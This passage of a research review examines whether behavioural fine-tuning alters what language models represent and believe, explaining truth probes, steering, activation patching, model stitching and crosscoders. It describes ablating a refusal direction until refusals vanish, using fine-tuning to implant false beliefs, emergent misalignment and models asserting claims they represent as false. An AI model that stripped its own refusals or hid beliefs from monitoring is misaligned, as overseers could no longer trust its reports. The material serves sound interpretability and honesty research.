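# Whether Behavioural Fine-Tuning Changes What a Language Model Represents and Believes

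## What fine-tuning could change inside a model

Behavioural fine-tuning is further training meant to change how a language model responds, not to teach it facts. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, stay neutral on political questions, avoid certain topics or keep to a certain tone. The training alters the same numerical weights that hold what the model learned earlier, so it may also affect that knowledge. If a model declines to describe a massacre, its answers may not show whether it has lost the facts or still has them and leaves them out.

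### From a prompt to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in most models. Each layer first updates the vector at each position in the text with information from that position and earlier ones, a step called attention, and then transforms the result with its own small network. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The vector for "Orleans" takes in information from "New", and the vector for "in" takes in information from all the words before it.

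The vector at one layer and one position is an activation. Each layer adds to the activation that it receives and does not replace it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule in one line:

activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + feed-forward update

After the last layer, the model uses only the activation at the last position. It multiplies this vector by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. For the New Orleans prompt, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

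Information can affect the answer only if it reaches the last position. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text. Information may be present in the middle of the network and never reach the last position. A representation is information about the input or the world that an observer can decode from the activations, and the readout is the process that turns represented information into an answer.

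A model's stored facts are in its weights, which stay fixed while the model answers. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) compares them to the beliefs of a sleeping person, who still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the weights would encode standing beliefs of this kind, and activations would encode judgements active at the moment. Training changes the weights, but most of the measurements in later sections are of activations, so researchers have to infer from them what happened to the stored facts.

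### What the stages of training do

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The model predicts the next token in passages from a huge corpus, and after each prediction the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. The result is a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with "George W. Bush" and then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. It already has the fact before anyone trains it to answer questions, but it hasn't learned to answer and then stop.

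Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a stage of post-training, trains the model on example prompts paired with good answers, which makes it more likely to produce similar answers. Lambert describes SFT as mostly teaching format and basic instruction-following, and the preference training that usually follows as mostly teaching style.

Preference training starts with people, or another model, judging which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where the function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on average, minus a penalty that grows as its output probabilities drift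 from those of the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model, and makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model being trained currently ranks the wrong way round.

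Developers now run several such stages in sequence. The pipeline for *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open family of models, applies SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, and finally aligns the model with a written charter.

Much of the research on fine-tuning saves computing resources by using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original weight matrix W₀ and trained only an addition to it, BA, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. Because B and A are thin matrices, their product can change the layer's output in only a few directions. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Subtracting BA restores the original weights. Training of this kind need not be shallow, since the addition changes the activations wherever it applies. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe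 It or Not*, used LoRA to implant false claims that a model then applied well outside its training examples.

The objectives of SFT, RLHF and DPO score text and do not refer to activations or stored facts. Even the penalty in RLHF restrains only the output probabilities. If the goal is a refusal, training will change whichever weights make the refusal more probable. A model that has lost the fact would score as well as one that still stores it but does not output it, so experiments are needed to determine which has happened.

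### Four possible changes

The mildest possibility is that training changes only the wording of answers: their length, tone and layout. An observer would then get the same verdict as before whenever the question forced a short one, such as yes or no, and would find the same information in the activations. Wording can move a long way. In the 70-billion-parameter version of *Apertus 1.5*, reinforcement learning cut the average reply on three chat benchmarks from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO then took it up to 495. (Benchmark scores rose at each stage too, so wording was not the only thing that changed.)

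A change in the readout goes further, altering the content of the answer but not the information the model represents. An observer would see new refusals or errors, but a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, would recover the correct information as well as it did before fine-tuning. Asking the question differently might or might not bring back the old answer.

A model's representation could also change without any visible effect. Its activations might stop separating true from false claims about some subject while the model kept giving the same answers by another route, and only internal measurements would reveal the change. Those measurements need care, because information can move within the activations without disappearing. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that one kind of fine-tuning rotated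 the truth direction, the direction in activation space that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. The cosine between the directions before and after fine-tuning was about 0.58, where 1 would mean no rotation. They therefore trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model.

Unlike the other things fine-tuning could change, belief cannot change alone, because a belief, in the sense defined below, includes both a way of representing a claim and a habit of relying on it. If a belief changed, an observer would see the model's direct answers, answers to related questions, plans, calculations and internal measurements all shift to the new claim together, while its tone and willingness to answer stayed the same.

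### Two models with the same wrong answer

Two hypothetical models both answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia (actually Canberra), so that question cannot distinguish them. One, the withholding model, was fine-tuned on a few hundred dialogues in which the assistant says Sydney and never mentions Canberra. The other, the believing model, was trained on thousands of generated encyclopaedia entries, news stories and travel guides that all treat Sydney as the capital, and it has come to believe them.

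Related questions might distinguish a model that withholds the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital from one that believes the capital is Sydney. A tester could ask each model to plan a school trip to the national capital, or to write a program that plots capital cities on a map. The withholding model learned what to say to only one kind of question, so it will probably still use Canberra in these tasks, while the believing model would use Sydney. Slocum and colleagues ran this kind of test on a model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. They had it write code for a smart oven, asked it about safety in bakery kitchens and requested an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The test can mislead, however. More thorough training could teach the withholding model to keep Canberra out of itineraries too, and the believing model may retain related facts, such as that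 parliament sits in Canberra, that bring some of its answers closer to the truth.

The tester can also challenge the model's answer. Sturgeon and colleagues always used the same challenge, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Slocum and colleagues told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, then asked it to answer from common sense. The withholding model would presumably give way sooner. But some models give way to almost any objection, and developers can train a model to be stubborn, so it is more useful to compare the result with how firmly the same model defends a fact that the fine-tuning did not target.

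Researchers can measure a model's internal activations instead of relying on its answers. They train a probe on unrelated true and false statements, then apply it to the activations for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and for the same sentence about Sydney. The probe should score the Canberra sentence as true in the withholding model, whatever that model says, and the Sydney sentence as true in the believing model. Activation patching, which copies activations from one model or run into another, can then test which activations cause the answer. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that probes may respond to a statement's coherence or likelihood rather than its truth. This is a particular problem for the believing model, because training on thousands of documents that describe Sydney as the capital would also make the Sydney sentence more likely as text.

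Real models show a similar contrast. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 historical personas, including Darwin. The models took on the identity in 98.4% of tests. The researchers measured changes in representation on a probe scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. False claims that the person would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, moved by only 0.05. The models defended these claims against 14.2% of challenges and reasoned from them in 34.5% of follow-up questions. The researchers also studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning on harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly. In that case, falsehoods that denied atrocities or praised their perpetrators moved by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of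 the time. The personas seem similar to the withholding model, while the misaligned model is closer to the believing one, although 0.28 is still far from 1.

A more intensive form of character training combined DPO with training on the character's descriptions of itself. The resulting models defended their claims 62.3% of the time when challenged, but shifted by only 0.124 on the probe scale. They therefore rank above the misaligned model on the challenge test and below it on the probe, although the comparison is loose because the sets of claims differed.

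### What counts as a belief

Whether a language model can believe anything is disputed, partly because philosophers have no agreed theory of belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist theories, which locate belief in internal representations, with dispositionalist ones, which define it by behaviour. *Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects as too simple the argument that models have beliefs because they know the capital of France and knowledge is a kind of belief. It argues that not every state that represents the world is a belief. Beliefs are judged by whether they are true, and a false one is defective.

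In this report's working definition, a belief is a claim that a model relies on across tasks, keeps under challenge and represents as it represents other facts it has learned. This follows the three properties that Slocum and colleagues measure, of which the first two are behavioural and the third is internal. Herrmann and Levinstein set stricter internal requirements. For them, a belief-like representation must be accurate on settled questions, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects, and the model must use it to produce its output. A model can meet any of these conditions to a greater or lesser degree. When a model's verdict depends on how the question is phrased, Chalmers suggests the term "in-between believing", which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel coined for people.

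Shanahan (2022) raises the main reservation in *Talking About Large Language Models*, arguing that a bare language model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, because it generates likely continuations of text and does not inhabit the world that human speakers share. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it, since humans track the truth even though evolution selected them for reproduction. Their reply shows only that belief is possible, and they claim no more than that. The definition above implies nothing about minds or consciousness.

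### What depends on the answer

What a model represents can differ from what it says without making the model dishonest. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception held by half of all people. A good model should be aware of the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. Honesty becomes a problem when a model represents a claim as false and asserts it anyway. Internal monitoring could in principle detect that mismatch, but if fine-tuning had changed the belief itself, there would be no mismatch to detect. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of models that interview job applicants and justify their recommendations, where an employer would want to know whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

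Accuracy also depends on whether fine-tuning constrains the readout or changes a belief. A constraint on the readout can be limited to the intended questions, leaving the underlying facts available for other uses, but a changed belief affects whatever the model infers from it. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, its estimates of the chance of finding exoplanets changed too.

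Political constraints raise both problems. If a censored model still represents an event that its developer trained it to deny, users are harmed by what the model withholds, but rewording the question, switching languages or training the model further may recover the information. If the training has replaced the belief, the model will also get the event wrong in timelines, translations and legal summaries that the censor never considered. Neutrality training poses a less obvious version of the problem. It may only teach a model to withhold its opinion on which party has the better tax policy. But if it also weakened the model's internal distinction between true and false claims about how a tax cut affected revenue, the model would be less accurate about economics even when nobody had asked it about politics.

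## How researchers read a model's internal state

To find out whether neutrality training has weakened a model's internal distinction between true and false claims about a tax cut, researchers have to measure that distinction without relying on the model's own statements. Some methods record the model's activations and test what an observer can decode from them. Others alter the activations and record how the answer changes. The two kinds support different conclusions, and impressive results from either can be very weak evidence.

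### A truth direction and its probe

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, find a truth direction by subtraction. They start with short statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". Before each statement they place four worked examples, so that the model continues with TRUE or FALSE, and they record the activation at the last position of the prompt in one chosen layer. Then they average the activations for each group and take the difference:

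t = mean activation for true statements − mean activation for false statements

To classify a new statement with activation h, Du and colleagues compute p = σ(h·t). The dot product h·t multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. They count the statement as "true" if p is above 0.5. They took this probe from earlier work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark.

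Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of several thousand. Two true statements have activations (2, 3) and (2, −1), which average (2, 1). Two false statements have activations (−2, 1) and (−2, −3), which average (−2, −1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives t = (4, 2). For a new statement with activation h = (1, −1), h·t = 4 − 2 = 2, so p is about 0.88. For one with h = (−1, 1), h·t = −2, so p is about 0.12.

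In this example, only the first coordinate separates the groups cleanly. The second varies widely within each group, but it still contributes to t because the two averages happen to differ. With few examples, such chance differences can dominate t. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared two such directions in the model Yi-1.5-9B, one for politically sensitive prompts and one for harmful requests. When Frank estimated the harm direction from 8 pairs of prompts, the cosine between the two directions was 0.83, which suggested that they were nearly the same. With 120 pairs it was 0.06, meaning they were almost unrelated. Frank recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

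More data will not help if the true and false statements differ in something besides truth. If the true statements mostly name famous cities and the false ones obscure cities, t will point partly towards fame. Du and colleagues therefore train the probe on five sets of statements and test it on a sixth with different subject matter. This test can still miss a shortcut that works on all six sets. When Laubrock applied probes trained on simple statements about cities to negated ones ("The city of Bokaro is not in China"), the probes for two base models classified true statements as false and false ones as true, apparently because they were detecting whether the city and the country belong together.

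The formula also has no adjustable threshold, so shifting every activation by the same amount can change how the probe classifies a statement. In the example, adding (5, 0) to every activation would leave the groups just as far apart but move the average false statement to (3, −1), where h·t = 10 and the probe classifies it as true. Subtracting the overall average activation first fixes this, as does using a probe that learns its own threshold, such as the logistic regressions that Laubrock trained.

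### Sensitivity and criterion

Accuracy is a poor way to compare a probe with the model's own answers, because it mixes the ability to tell two classes apart with a preference for one answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates them. For a judge of true and false statements, a hit is a true statement judged true, and a false alarm is a false statement judged true. Sensitivity, written d′, is

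d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. A judge with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

The criterion, c, measures the preference for one answer. It is minus the average of the same two z values, so here it is 0. Suppose the judge has the same evidence but requires one standard deviation more of it before answering "true". Hits fall to 50% and false alarms to about 2%. With equal numbers of true and false statements, accuracy drops from 84% to 74%. The criterion rises from 0 to 1, but d′ is still about 2.

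This separation is useful because language models often give almost everything the same answer, and counting hits then reveals little. When Laubrock asked models whether texts came from a human or an AI, more than 95% of the answers were identical in 23 of 36 conditions. Laubrock therefore used the difference between the log probabilities of the two answer words as a graded score. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher for "AI" than a randomly chosen human text, and it converts to sensitivity as d′ = √2 · z(AUC). An AUC of 0.5 means no sensitivity, and 0.92 corresponds to a d′ of about 2. The same calculation works for a probe's scores, so the probe and the model's answers can be compared on one scale.

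A response bias cannot push sensitivity below zero. It raises or lowers the score of every item by the same amount, so an item that scored above another still does. Even a judge who answers "true" to everything has as many false alarms as hits, proportionally, which indicates no sensitivity and not negative sensitivity. If d′ is reliably negative, the evidence itself must be in the wrong order, with false statements tending to score higher than true ones. The judge may be relying on a cue that works for other material and misleads here. (In a small sample, d′ can also dip below zero by chance.)

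Real models fit the theory only approximately. When Laubrock raised the stated share of AI texts in the prompt from 20% to 80%, the criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model was already giving nearly every text the same answer. Sensitivity should have stayed constant, but it changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, so a difference of that size between two models is weak evidence that their sensitivity differs. The method also caps d′ at a value that depends on the number of items (3.64 for 100 pairs of statements, 4.54 for 748), so two models at the maximum may still differ in sensitivity.

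### Controls for probes

Frank showed how easily a probe can reach a perfect score. The study used 24 prompts on subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, such as Tiananmen Square, and 24 matched prompts on other subjects. In Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each activation has 4,096 dimensions. A probe trained on all 48 prompts classified all of them correctly at every layer Frank tested. But a probe for food versus technology, trained on eight prompts of each kind, also scored 100%. Frank then randomly shuffled the political labels 200 times, and the probe still reached 100% from the third layer onwards.

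Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is expected whether or not the model represents political sensitivity, because a flat boundary can almost always separate 48 points in 4,096 dimensions according to their labels, even if the labels are random. Similarly, if three points in a plane do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two.

The real test of a probe is its accuracy on prompts that were not used to train it. On these, probes trained with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, which is chance, while probes trained with the true labels scored between 73% and 100% across eight models. In a stricter test, Frank trained each probe on five political topics and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy at each model's best layer was between 94% and 100%, but Frank picked that layer after seeing the results, and some of the test sets contained only two prompts.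 The matched prompts also avoided subjects connected with the party, so a probe that only detected references to China might do well on the sixth topic too.

A probe's held-out accuracy can also come entirely from differences in wording. In Laubrock's study, simple classifiers that used word counts and no model activations separated human from AI texts at least as well as the probes did. For short chat messages, a probe on the averaged input vectors, taken before the first layer, did about as well as probes on deep layers. The activations certainly contained the information, but the network may have only passed it along from the input.

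Frank proposes that any study claiming that a model "encodes" a concept should state which of four levels its evidence reaches.

| Level | Test | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separability | A probe fits its own training examples | The categories differ somehow; with few examples, even random labels pass |
| 2. Generalisation | The probe classifies a category left out of its training | The activations carry something general, beyond particular topics |
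| 3. Causal intervention | Removing the probe's direction changes behaviour | The direction takes part in producing the behaviour |
| 4. Failure analysis | Researchers examine how the model goes wrong after the removal | What the direction carries, such as a signal to censor or the facts themselves |

The step from the second level to the third is the important one here, because a model need not use information that an observer can decode. If the two-coordinate model above chose its answer from the second coordinate alone, a probe could still read truth perfectly from the first, but changing the first would never alter an answer. Yi-1.5-9B may be a real example. Frank's probes distinguished political prompts from others in its activations, but the model refused none of the political prompts in English. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of problems with the data, so the example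 is suggestive at most. Researchers can test whether a model uses information by steering, patching or stitching, because these methods let them change the computation and observe the effect on the answer.

### Pushing an activation along a direction

Steering adds a direction t to the model's activations h while the model is running. Du and colleagues replace h with h + λt, using λ = 1 to push a false statement towards TRUE and λ = −1 to push a true one towards FALSE. In the two-coordinate example, adding t = (4, 2) moves the average false statement from (−2, −1) to (2, 1), the position of the average true statement. This necessarily changes the probe's classification, because t defines the probe, so the experiment tests whether the model's answer changes too.

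To measure this, Du and colleagues take the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, which runs from −1 to 1. For false statements, the effect of steering is

(difference after − difference before) / (1 − difference before)

If the push raises the difference from −0.6 to 0.68, the effect is 1.28 / 1.6 = 0.8, or 80% of the largest possible change.

Researchers can also remove a direction, which they call ablation. They scale the direction to length 1, giving v̂, and subtract the part of the activation that lies along it: h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂. This moves the statement at (1, −1) to (0.6, −1.2), where the probe gives exactly 0.5. Frank's version multiplies the subtracted part by a strength α. A strength of 1 removes the component. Refusals in Qwen3-8B disappeared at a strength of 8, which reverses the component and makes it seven times as large, so it is closer to steering hard in reverse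 than to removal.

A large enough push in almost any direction may change a model's answer, so a changed answer alone does not show that the chosen direction is special. Frank repeated the ablation with directions for sentiment and formality and with a random direction. Laubrock compared each steering effect with the effects of 100 control directions, half random and half taken from differences between arbitrary groups of texts. Laubrock also ran a positive control, pushing along the direction in which the model's own answers already varied. In 4 of 25 settings, this push had no more effect than control pushes of the same length, so if the truth or authorship direction also failed in those settings, that would be weak evidence that it has no influence on the model's answers.

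Strong steering can create activations that no ordinary text produces. In the authorship tests, Laubrock's standard steering strength kept activations within the normal range for only 48% to 77% of the texts. At the last position, just before the answer, the difference between the two classes' average activations already reflects how the model answers them. Across the 25 settings, the predicted effect of steering there correlated at 0.91 with the difference in the unsteered answers. Laubrock therefore treats steering at that position as a consistency check rather than independent evidence.

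### Moving activations and layers between models

Activation patching changes a model's internal state using activations from another run instead of an artificial push. Du and colleagues first run the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one of equal length, "The city of Seattle is in France", storing the activations at every layer and position. They then rerun the Seattle sentence, overwriting one activation with its counterpart from the Paris run, and record log[P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)], which compares the model's probabilities of answering TRUE and FALSE. If this value rises sharply, the Paris activation carried information that the answer depends on.

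Repeating the third run for every layer and position produces a map of where the relevant information is. Du and colleagues average these maps over many pairs of statements and interpret them as showing where the model stores the fact. This interpretation is debatable because an activation may carry information that the model retrieved at an earlier layer or position. Before comparing models, they also divide the maps' values into 20 bands and set the lower ten to zero, which makes the maps easier to read but hides weak effects.

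The same technique can compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. Both models process the same prompt, and the researcher copies activations from one to the other at selected positions, such as those of the statement or the question after it. Laubrock reports how much of the difference between the models this transfers, as a fraction. For example, if the base model has a d′ of 0.6 and the fine-tuned model has a d′ of 3.2, a base model that reaches 1.9 after patching has gained half the difference.

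A patch shows where a difference is at a given layer but not which computation produced it, because the copied activations include everything those positions gathered from the layers below. A null result is also ambiguous. Replacing the statement's activations halfway up the network may do nothing because information from the original activations has already reached the positions after it. Laubrock first patched only two layers, then repeated the experiment at twelve, since an effect confined to a few layers is easy to miss.

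Model stitching exchanges whole blocks of layers between models. Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint (a version of a model saved at some point in training) with the upper layers of another and measured how well the hybrid answered. If a hybrid with the base model's lower layers and the fine-tuned model's upper layers performs like the base model, the weights responsible for the change are probably in the lower layers. The layers work together without adjustment because both checkpoints descend from the same pretrained weights.

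Unrelated networks need an extra trained layer to translate between them, and this layer can make them look similar when they are not. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched networks trained on different tasks, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) describes one way this can happen, in which the translation layer produces activations far outside the receiving network's normal range that still lead to correct outputs. Networks that rely on different cues can also look misleadingly similar, according to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. Successful stitching between unrelated models is therefore weak evidence that they represent the same things.

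Laubrock's method avoids the translation layer, but the hybrids could still behave unlike either original checkpoint. When judging textbook summaries, 10 of 36 hybrids had a sensitivity reliably outside the range of the two checkpoints. On a control task that fine-tuning had barely changed, this happened in only 1 of 28 cases. But the control task was much easier for the models, so hybrids may still become erratic whenever a judgement is close to chance. Joining two checkpoints at one layer without a translation layer also has the same effect as patching every position at that layer, so agreement between stitching and patching is not independent confirmation.

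### Testing one model's probe on another

Probe transfer tests whether fine-tuning has changed the direction that carries a given kind of information. Du and colleagues trained a truth probe on a base model's activations, applied it to the post-trained model, and compared its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the post-trained model. Similar accuracy means the base model's direction still separates true from false statements after post-training.

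If the old probe fails after fine-tuning, the information may have disappeared or only moved. Suppose fine-tuning rotated the activations in the two-coordinate example by a quarter turn, moving the average true statement from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). The old probe would score it −4 + 4 = 0 and give a probability of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, but a new probe trained on the rotated activations would separate true and false statements as well as before.

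Laubrock standardises each checkpoint's activations separately to exclude simple changes of position and scale. The transfer deficit is then the loss in d′ when the probe comes from the other checkpoint, averaged over both directions. This deficit can be misleadingly small if the task is too easy. On the textbook summaries, 89% of the probe scores at the text positions were at their maximum, so a moderate change would have been hard to detect.

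Researchers also compare whole sets of activations without first choosing a concept to look for. Centred kernel alignment, for example, measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, regardless of rotation. Laubrock warns that the standard version gives inflated values when researchers compare a few hundred texts in about 4,000 dimensions. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) raises a broader objection, based on comparisons between artificial networks and brains. It argues that such scores indicate how well an observer can read information from a population of neurons, and that two populations can match on them while organising the information quite differently.

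### Breaking activations into features

Probes find only what researchers have thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches without labels. It starts from the assumption that a model represents concepts as directions and packs in more of them than it has dimensions, which is possible if only a few are active at once. The autoencoder learns a long list of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation from a small selection:

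activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant

Each f gives the strength of one feature, and nearly all of these strengths are zero. An error term holds whatever the sum does not reconstruct. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and can check the interpretation by using the feature to steer the model.

A crosscoder extends this to two models. It gives each feature a single strength for a given text but two directions, one for each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B in this way. They classified features by the relative lengths of the two directions:

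½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / the larger of the two)

If a feature's chat and base directions are equally long, its score is 0.5 and it counts as shared. If the chat direction has length 2 and the base direction has length 0.2, the score is 0.95. Features that score 0.9 or higher count as "chat-only", but they are not necessarily concepts that the model acquired in chat training.

Minder and colleagues found that most features that appeared chat-only in a standard crosscoder were not specific to the chat model. Standard training penalises the length of every direction, so it can shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero even when the base model has the feature in a weaker form. The crosscoder may also describe one concept with a single feature in the chat model and a combination of others in the base model. Both errors make concepts that the base model already had look new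 in the chat model. The researchers instead trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the length penalty and keeps only the most active features in each batch of text. Most of the resulting chat-only features passed their checks. One responded when a user stated something false, and several responded to different grounds for refusal.

They also tested whether the features affected behaviour. They inserted the chat model's version of the features into base-model activations, ran these through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Using all the features closed 78% of the gap near the start of a reply, but only 59% over the full reply. Across full replies, the error term carried at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the features did, so a comparison based only on named features would miss much of that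 behaviour.

Crosscoders can also compare models from different developers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the crosscoder's feature dictionary for each model, because the standard design favours shared features. Although they did not specify what to look for, the crosscoder found a feature in Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and steering with it changed the model's censorship. In tests on artificial data, where the correct features were known, their design recovered more of the features unique to one model than the standard design did, but usually produced more false positives.

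A crosscoder cannot tell a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is the most serious one for the question of what fine-tuning changes. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) approached the problem by training sparse autoencoders on base models only and applying them to the chat versions. The autoencoders reconstructed both sets of activations about equally well, which suggests that chat training did not add many new directions. Some of the base model's features had begun to respond to harmful instructions after chat training, and interventions on those features confirmed that they contributed to refusals.

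## What ordinary post-training does to stored facts and the sense of truth

The first support for the idea that post-training mostly reuses what a base model already knows came from behavioural evidence that a base model needs little training to become a usable assistant. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on only 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, and used no preference training. On 300 new prompts, human raters judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

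Raters who compare whole answers cannot tell whether each fact survived. The superficial alignment hypothesis's claim about abilities also soon met objections. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that scores in maths, coding and multi-step question answering kept rising with more fine-tuning examples, and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that changing only the output layer could make a base model safe and less toxic, but could not raise it to the level of the fully trained model on maths or on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

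In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that the superficial alignment hypothesis holds once it is stated precisely. They ask how short a program can be and still reach a chosen score, given the base model's weights. For the base version of Olmo 3 32B, 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) were enough to reach 72.2% on school maths problems, where the base models scored below 30% unaided. This measures how little information a developer must add to bring out an ability, so a model could pass the test and still have lost some facts.

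### A wrapper around an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, pretrained a small transformer to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count only b. In the fine-tuning data, strings tended to have exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one. It apparently learned to do this, and they called the added step a wrapper. When they deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the model went back to counting a's and got worse at the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the model's activations.

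They then trained small story-writing models to stop using plot twists. Afterwards, two of these models put twists in 12% of their stories, the same rate as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 300 steps of retraining on stories with twists, the two models reached 69% and 81%, while the control reached 44%. The two models had evidently kept some of what they had learned about twists in pretraining.

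The counting result depends partly on a shortcut that the researchers planted in the data. It also depends on the learning rate. When the rate was higher and the model had barely seen the fine-tuning task in pretraining, the probe recovered the old count less well. Jain and colleagues found that old abilities persist, and later comparisons of full-sized models support this, but they also show more than superficial changes in the models' representations.

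### Where a model looks up a fact

Du and colleagues made the most direct comparison for facts. They studied the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's Instruct version, and a version trained only with SFT on the open Tulu 3 dataset. They also studied a similar trio of Mistral models. The Llama SFT model is not an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct model, so differences between the two do not isolate the effect of preference training.

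Their statements covered the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons between numbers, and some were negated. Causal tracing, their version of activation patching, requires pairs that match token for token, such as the Paris and Seattle sentences, so they had only 25 to 487 usable pairs per set for Llama. Post-training might mainly affect the facts it covers, so they also had GPT-4o extract 100 facts from the Tulu data and write a false version of each.

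In the base and post-trained models, patching had an effect at the subject (the city), the object (the country) and the last position. Across the seven sets, the correlation between the patching maps for Llama's base and Instruct versions ranged from 0.98 to 0.998. The range was almost the same when the base version was compared with the SFT version, and in both comparisons the correlation was at least 0.997 for facts from the Tulu data. Mistral's results were similar except for the SFT model on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation was −0.08. That model assigned "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false statements, so nearly any patch appeared to work.

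The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Because weak effects were set to zero, two maps can agree at many positions only because neither shows a strong effect there. For statements of the form "x is smaller than y", the base and Instruct maps correlated at 0.98 even though they differed at one point by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps support the claim that both models retrieve a fact from much the same places, but they leave open whether the models retrieve the same information.

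### Old activations in the new model

Du and colleagues compared the content of the two models' activations by copying activations from one model into the other. Patching the base model's activations into a false statement in the post-trained model almost always moved the answer towards "TRUE". Patching in the other direction often failed.

The post-trained model could use the base model's activations, so post-training had not overwritten the base model's way of representing a city's location. But patching did not work in the other direction, so post-training had changed something. Du and colleagues conclude that the old representations remain usable and that post-training develops new ones alongside them.

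The statements were the same for both models, so a new representation need not contain a new fact. The base model may fail to use a patch because the copied activation carries something else, perhaps information about the format of the expected answer. Du and colleagues present these results as heat maps without summary numbers, so "almost always" and "often" cannot be made more precise.

### A stable truth direction and a changed refusal direction

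The truth directions of the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama had high cosine similarity. Du and colleagues tested whether they were also interchangeable, then did the same for the refusal direction, the direction in activation space associated with declining a request. They computed the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts.

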